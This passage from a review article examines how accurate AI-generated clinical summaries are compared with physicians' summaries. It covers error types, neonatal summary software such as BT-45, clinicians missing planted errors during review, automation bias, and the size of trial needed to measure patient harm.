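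The quality of the human summaries probably matters more. The GPs in the study by Shemtob and colleagues had attended workshops on summarising, and took a median of seven minutes just to read each record. Few GPs could spare that long in a ten-minute appointment, so the summaries in the study were probably better than GPs could manage in practice. Yesil attributes the poor human summaries in London to rushed doctors. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because physicians in San Francisco also wrote their summaries during ordinary work, and those had very low scores for potential harm. The two studies may have used different harm scales, but hospitals also differ in who writes summaries and how well.

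The sample can also make doctors' summaries look better than they usually are. In the Dutch hospital, only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged during the study week had a finished letter from a physician. If doctors finish straightforward letters first, the study would have left out many of the cases they find hardest to summarise.

Length explains much of the difference in completeness between AI and physician summaries. At NYU Langone, the AI drafts averaged 282 words and the physicians' versions 226, and raters found the AI drafts more complete. In the Netherlands, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, and raters found the physicians' more complete. In San Francisco, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were more concise and less comprehensive than the physicians'. A developer could probably reduce omissions by asking for longer summaries, but these would contain more clutter.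 Studies should therefore give the AI and the physicians the same word limit, as Shemtob and colleagues did, or at least report the lengths.

Quality ratings do not always match error counts. In the San Francisco study, summaries received similar ratings despite a large difference in errors. In the British study, clinicians' summaries received higher ratings even though the raters found about as many inaccuracies in them and thought they omitted more.

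### Different authors make different errors

Omissions made up 60% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors in San Francisco and 47% of the physicians'. Hallucinations made up 8% of the model's errors and 17% of the physicians'. The physicians' larger share does not necessarily mean that they invented more, since they may have known things that nobody had written down.

The AI errors at NYU Langone often involved the order of events. GPT-4 could not read a whole record at once, so the software summarised the notes, combined those summaries into daily ones, and then summarised the changes from day to day. This process could put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues note that newer models can read much more text at once and do not need it.

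AI can also invent a reason for a real event. In one of the simulated GP records, a doctor increased a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. GPT-4 wrote that the doctor increased it because the diabetes was becoming less well controlled, although the patient had not yet had the blood test that would show this. A doctor reading the summary could conclude that the treatment was failing.

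Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A doctor who had just made the call would be unlikely to make that mistake, but might well forget to write down a follow-up test. A hospital that switches from one to the other may therefore see a new kind of error even if the total number of errors stays the same.

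### Is it enough to match clinicians?

Shemtob and colleagues argue that AI summaries may not need to be better than clinicians' to be worth using. Reading a record took the GPs over 70% of a standard appointment, while GPT-4 produced a summary in a median of 16 seconds. If the AI and clinician summaries are equally accurate, the doctor can spend the time saved with the patient.

The argument is even stronger where clinicians don't currently write summaries. British GPs don't usually write one before an appointment, so an AI summary with a few errors could still be an improvement if the doctor would otherwise skim the record and miss something important.

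To use this argument, a hospital first needs good evidence that the error rates match. Counts of 11 and 12 inaccuracies are not enough, because even if the errors were independent, the true AI rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half the clinicians' rate to about twice it. The London researchers used a better method, a non-inferiority test. They decided in advance how much worse the AI summaries could be and still be acceptable, then tested whether the results ruled out a larger gap. But their main measure was whether clinicians would approve a summary, so a hospital worried about safety would want a similar test for serious errors.

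Doing as well as clinicians is also a weak reason to recommend a system if clinicians' own summaries are poor. If 45% of those summaries carry a substantial risk of harm, a system that does equally badly saves time but leaves patients no safer.

Another objection is that machine errors can repeat. Suppose that doctors and an AI system each report a cancelled drug as given in 1% of summaries. If two doctors make this mistake independently, both will make it about the same patient in only

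1% × 1% = 0.01%

of cases, so a second doctor's account would nearly always expose the first doctor's error. But if the system makes the mistake whenever a cancellation appears in a certain part of the record, then its nursing handover, discharge summary and letter to the GP could all contain the same false statement. Every hospital that uses the system could have the same problem.

There is some evidence that software errors repeat in this way. One example is the database table that BT-Nurse misread. Fox and colleagues describe another, a consultation in which the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment but two of the three scribes recorded it as given. Different products can evidently make the same mistake, though we can't tell from one consultation how often this happens.

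However, repeated errors are easier to fix. An engineer who corrects how a system reads cancelled orders fixes the problem for every patient, but no single correction would stop thousands of doctors from making the same mistake. AI errors also don't always repeat. At Mount Sinai, most regenerated summaries differed in meaning from the originals, so some errors probably appeared in one version but not the other. Hospitals should test how a system handles particular situations as well as its average error rate, because an error that affects 1% of all patients may affect every patient with a cancelled order.

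Subramanian and Rosner suggest that clinicians who work with AI may start to copy its errors and biases. AI could then match human error rates because the clinicians had got worse. A hospital would need to measure its clinicians' error rate before introducing the system for later comparisons to be fair.

A further objection is that the treating clinician knows things that are missing from the record. Suppose a doctor cancels gentamicin by telling the nurse, and nobody records the cancellation. The doctor can still write a correct summary, but an AI system's input won't show that the patient never received the drug. If evaluators check both summaries against the record, they will mark the doctor's statement as an error and may accept the system's false one.

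This could have affected the San Francisco comparison. If all the physicians' apparent hallucinations were true statements based on what they knew about their patients, their error rate would fall from 1.82 to 1.51 per summary. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 2.91 would then be nearly twice as high, instead of 60% higher. The British study avoided this problem because the patients were invented and nobody summarised a record they had written, so it could not measure the benefit of knowing a real patient.

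A doctor with time to edit an AI draft properly can add what they know from the bedside, so the more useful comparison for many hospitals is between doctors with and without a draft. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot randomised trial that made this comparison and also tested AI alone. Clinicians who used AI produced the highest-rated discharge summaries, averaging 7.8 out of 10. AI alone scored lowest in most areas, though its score for possible harm was comparable to that of clinicians without AI. The trial used simulated cases, so clinicians could not add bedside knowledge as they could with real patients.

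## Do readers catch the errors, and do the errors change decisions?

An error in a summary can harm a patient only if it changes what somebody does. In task-based evaluation, researchers test for that change by giving people a text, asking them to do the job it is meant to support, and measuring how well they do it. With the invented patient, they could give some doctors the generated summary and others the full record, then ask both groups what they would do next. Doctors who had only the summary would probably not look for an infection, because it leaves out the fever.

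### Graphs against text

The BabyTalk project built on an experiment of this kind. Monitors in neonatal intensive care usually display their readings as graphs. In 2005, Law, Freer and colleagues showed staff either graphs or a human-written summary of the same data, and asked what treatment the baby needed. According to Reiter and colleagues, staff were more likely to choose correctly with the text. Hunter and colleagues say, more cautiously, that good text can work better in some circumstances. Some of the summaries had taken several hours to write, so no ward could have produced them routinely. BT-45 was an attempt to generate such summaries with software.

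To test BT-45, the researchers recruited 35 nurses and doctors, both junior and senior. Medical experts picked 24 sets of real data and, for each one, sorted 18 possible actions into appropriate, inappropriate and neutral. Every participant saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as BT-45 text, along with some background on the baby. They had three minutes per scenario to tick the actions they would take. The researchers rotated the formats among participants, so that no format had only the easy scenarios. The score was

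score = appropriate actions chosen / all appropriate actions − inappropriate actions chosen / all inappropriate actions

One scenario had four appropriate actions (adjust the monitoring equipment, comfort the baby, manage the temperature and analyse a blood sample) and 12 inappropriate ones. A nurse who ticked the first two and also ordered an unnecessary X-ray would score 2/4 − 1/12, or about 0.42. A nurse who ticked every box, or none, would score zero.

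Participants averaged 0.39 with the human-written texts, 0.34 with BT-45's texts and 0.33 with the graphs. The last two did not differ significantly. In scenarios with four appropriate actions, the 0.05 difference between the human-written texts and BT-45's is equivalent to one extra appropriate action in every five scenarios. The differences were largest among junior nurses.

The score counts all appropriate actions equally, which is a weakness. The experts named adjusting the equipment as the main action in this scenario, but a nurse who chose only that would score 0.25, while one who chose the other three and ignored the faulty sensor would score 0.75. An unnecessary blood transfusion would lower the score by 0.08, the same as an unnecessary X-ray. An evaluation that measures decisions therefore still needs to grade severity.

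### Why the human texts worked better

BT-45's disadvantage came from three of the eight kinds of scenario:

| Main action needed | Human-written text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust CPAP (breathing support) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Extubate (remove the breathing tube) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
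| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Results in the equipment scenarios suffered because BT-45 tended to leave out sensor faults. In the temperature scenarios, the facts were mostly present, but BT-45 didn't always bring them together. In one scenario, it gave the baby's core temperature as 36.4 and the peripheral temperature as 34.0, then reported in the next paragraph that the peripheral temperature had decreased to 33.4. The human author wrote that the baby was warm centrally but that the peripheral temperature had drifted down from 34 to 33.3 over the 45 minutes. Someone checking each claim separately would find little difference in accuracy between the two texts, but a nurse needs to compare the two temperatures, and BT-45 left the nurse to do it. Across all 24 scenarios, its texts had 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared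 with three in the human texts.

In the "no action" scenarios, little had happened, and the reader needed to know that. BT-45 listed events well but described the whole period poorly.

BT-45 also presented events out of order. In the scenario with the faulty sensor, somebody examined the baby at 13:50, before the three attempts to place a line. BT-45's text mentions the examination in its last sentence, after events from as late as 14:04, so a reader with three minutes to decide has to work out the order of events. Reiter and colleagues traced many of the problems to this lack of a coherent narrative.

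Counting errors would have missed most of this, and so would comparing the content with that of the human texts. The researchers measured how much each pair of texts overlapped in the events they mentioned, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average was only 0.21, but overlap did not correlate significantly with the gap in decision scores. Making BT-45 choose the same events as the human writers would therefore not necessarily have improved decisions.

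Unlike staff on a real ward, participants had no baby to look at. They also saw one format at a time, so the results don't show how well generated text would supplement graphs, one of the uses Reiter and colleagues suggested. An error that affected none of the 18 actions couldn't lower the score, even if it could have been dangerous later.

### BT-Nurse on the ward

The test of BT-Nurse was more realistic but relied on a softer measure, nurses' opinions. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* describes a supervised two-month test in Edinburgh, in which nurses read summaries of babies in their own care. 54 of the unit's 93 nurses took part. They made 165 assessments of 148 summaries, covering 31 babies, because both the outgoing and the incoming nurse read 17 of the summaries. Outgoing nurses judged whether the text would help them write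 their own end-of-shift summary, and incoming nurses judged whether it would help them plan care.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

An evaluation that tested only whether readers found the text clear would have missed the drop from 90% to 59%. Missing content probably explains much of the drop. Nurses made 109 comments asking for more information, partly because BT-Nurse covered only two of ten body systems. Eight comments were about problems with the narrative, such as missing links between an observation and the treatment that followed, which suggests that BT-Nurse still had BT-45's weakness.

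The 70% accuracy rating doesn't mean that 70% of the summaries had no errors. Nurses disagreed in only nine assessments that the text was accurate, but they made 46 comments about incorrect content. Unless most of those comments were about a few summaries, nurses must often have found a mistake and still chosen "neutral" or even "agree".

Outgoing nurses, who had just spent a shift with the baby, rejected the text as inaccurate in 9.6% of assessments, compared with 2.2% for incoming nurses. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly overall, but it makes sense that outgoing nurses would reject the text more often. The night nurse for the invented patient would know that nobody gave the gentamicin, while the doctor arriving in the morning would have to look it up.

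Ratings can also reveal benefits that an error count would miss. One nurse wrote that BT-Nurse had identified a change in the baby's heart rate trend that the nurse had missed. But Hunter and colleagues thought the software needed considerable engineering, and higher accuracy in particular, before a trial of patient outcomes would be realistic.

### Is a clinician's signature a safeguard?

Hospitals that use language models generally rely on a clinician to check each draft. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). Researchers can test fairly easily whether the check works by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many remain after review.

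PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians caught errors in draft replies to patients' messages, a different task from summarising data. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% thought the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

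epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes the errors as either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each one, so only 25% to 35% caught it. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed the error in about 67% of the faulty drafts overall, so they must have edited between a fifth and a third of the drafts and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a physician checked the draft for errors.

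The same thing happened in a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which clinicians prepared discharge documents either from standard templates or by editing a language model's draft. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only six of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

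Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same people reviewed the same drafts. Reviewers may notice an added claim because they wonder where it came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation does come from the record, so it looks right to anyone who doesn't check the original. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. If this explanation is correct, clinicians will catch hallucinations more often than misstatements, and would very likely miss the error in the invented patient's potassium of 5.6. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because there were only 22 errors of each kind.

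Less experienced readers may do worse. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians were no better at spotting the errors when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and the result may not carry over to senior doctors.

Omissions pose a different problem because the draft contains nothing for the reviewer to question. In the study of CARE, even clinicians asked to find missing content highlighted only about half of it without help.

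Editing can remove correct content. In a Korean hospital, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 patients. JUCM reports that the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, slightly below the 4.34 for the unedited drafts but above the 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote by hand. Some of the cuts may have been justified, but a hospital can't assume that every edit improves a note.

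On the whole, though, review does seem to help. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, the randomised pilot from Kyoto, had 17 eye doctors write or edit documents about six simulated patients:

| Overall score out of 10 | Discharge summaries | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Written by a doctor | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft edited by a doctor | 7.8 | 8.0 |

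Editing raised the scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points. Only one specialist rated each case, so nobody knows whether another would have agreed, and the overall score mixes accuracy with style. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one, out of roughly seven minutes, and editing a referral took almost a minute longer than writing one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The doctors evidently did more than skim the drafts, and their editing took up most of the time that the drafts were supposed to save. If a ward expects drafts to save a lot of time, its doctors may be reviewing them much less thoroughly than the doctors in Kyoto did.

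### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than is warranted. A reader may accept a false statement because software produced it, or may not look for a problem because the output omits it. Those studies don't prove that automation bias caused the missed errors, although it is an obvious explanation. People overlook mistakes in human writing too, and all of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study reviewed AI drafts, so the results can't show whether they would have caught more errors in a draft they believed a colleague had written.

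More direct evidence comes from diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. They did not know that one group received sound suggestions and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. Ashoo gives the groups' scores as 90% and 76% respectively.

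If the flawed advice had no effect on the physicians who never asked for it, the drop among those who did would be large, about 14/0.7, or 20 percentage points. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, not with no advice. If physicians would have scored 80% on their own, for example, ten of the 14 points would be help that the group given flawed advice didn't get, and only four would be damage from trusting a wrong answer. Ashoo also concludes that training made no difference. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but can't show whether training helped.

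Clinicians seem to defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before making up their own minds. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found this, though the clinicians also showed some resilience to AI errors. This is a problem for drafted summaries, which are meant to be the clinician's starting point. A doctor could read the record and note the main problems before opening the summary, but the software would then save much less time.

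Warnings might be an easier remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests one in a trial where 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Including cases with correct advice is sensible, because only those cases can show whether a warning reduces the number of errors physicians accept by making them reject everything.

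Other evidence suggests that clinicians do not accept AI text uncritically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes African clinics where clinicians received a model's comments on their plans. They changed nothing in 62% of encounters, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. In one encounter with major changes, after the model flagged chronic faecal soiling in a child with a cough and abdominal pain, the clinician added a diagnosis and treated it. The changes to plans also show that AI text does alter treatment, so incorrect text could alter it too.

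Both findings can be true, because rejecting a clumsy draft and noticing a wrong number in a good one are different skills. Better models may make wrong numbers harder to notice. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, four of the 18 drafts were faulty, so the physicians had a reason to keep checking, but a reader who sees an error in only one of every 500 drafts may well stop.

### Do the errors harm patients?

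Most of the evidence concerns potential harm, apart from individual cases such as the patient in Healthwatch England's report who was wrongly told of nerve damage. For example, Williams and colleagues had a physician score GPT-4's errors by what might happen if someone relied on the text. In the children's emergency department, reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. Only 58 of those began as AI drafts, so the true rate for AI-drafted records could still be as high as 5%.

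Actual harm is hard to observe because so much has to happen between the error and the injury. The rate of harm is roughly

serious errors per summary × share that reviewers miss × share that a reader acts on × share of those actions that injure someone

Suppose one summary in 100 has a serious error, reviewers miss two thirds of these errors, readers act on half of the missed ones, and one such action in ten causes an injury. Apart from the share missed, which is Biro and colleagues' figure, these numbers are invented. They give

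0.01 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00033,

or one injury per 3,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 30,000 summaries a year would injure ten patients, and might not connect any of them with the software. The invented patient shows why. If a doctor blames the gentamicin and the kidneys fail a week later, the staff will see a sick patient whose kidneys were already getting worse. Somebody would have to compare the old summary with the drug chart to discover that it was wrong, and then establish that the doctor had relied on it. Omissions are even less likely to come to light, since nobody remembers not reading something.

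Staff can report only the errors they notice, so a low number of incident reports could mean that a system is safe or that its readers miss its mistakes.

### Trials that measure outcomes

A randomised trial compares all the patients in one group with all those in the other, so researchers don't need to trace each injury to its cause, but the trial has to be large. If serious harm affects one patient in 1,000 without a tool and two in 1,000 with it, the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates gives about 23,500 patients per group. The number would be higher if researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

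A big health system could run a trial with numbers like that. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is the registration of a 90-day trial in which 284 outpatient clinicians either have an AI tool that summarises charts or work as usual. If each clinician saw 200 patients in that time, each group would have about 28,000 patients. But the main outcome is clinicians' perceived workload, and the exploratory outcomes include time, satisfaction and patients' experience. The registration lists no measure of errors or harm, so the trial may show that the tool makes work easier without showing whether it makes care safer.

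That choice of outcomes is common, at least for scribes. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, reports a review that found health systems measure user satisfaction and neglect patient safety.

The trial in the children's emergency department measured whether AI drafts changed how well families' understanding matched the record at follow-up. It found no detectable difference between the two groups (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest loss, and 36 of the 153 children were not included in the analysis.

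Another option is to measure clinicians' decisions, which come between the text and any injury. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a large randomised trial of AI advice, experts reviewed 2,000 encounters. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the AI. For the most serious alerts, the experts also judged the quality of the advice, whether the clinician followed it, and whether that decision was justified. The same method would work for summaries of patient data. Reviewers could find errors left in signed summaries, such as a false potassium value, then check the rest of each record to see whether the next clinician repeated the error, ordered another test or treated the patient for it.
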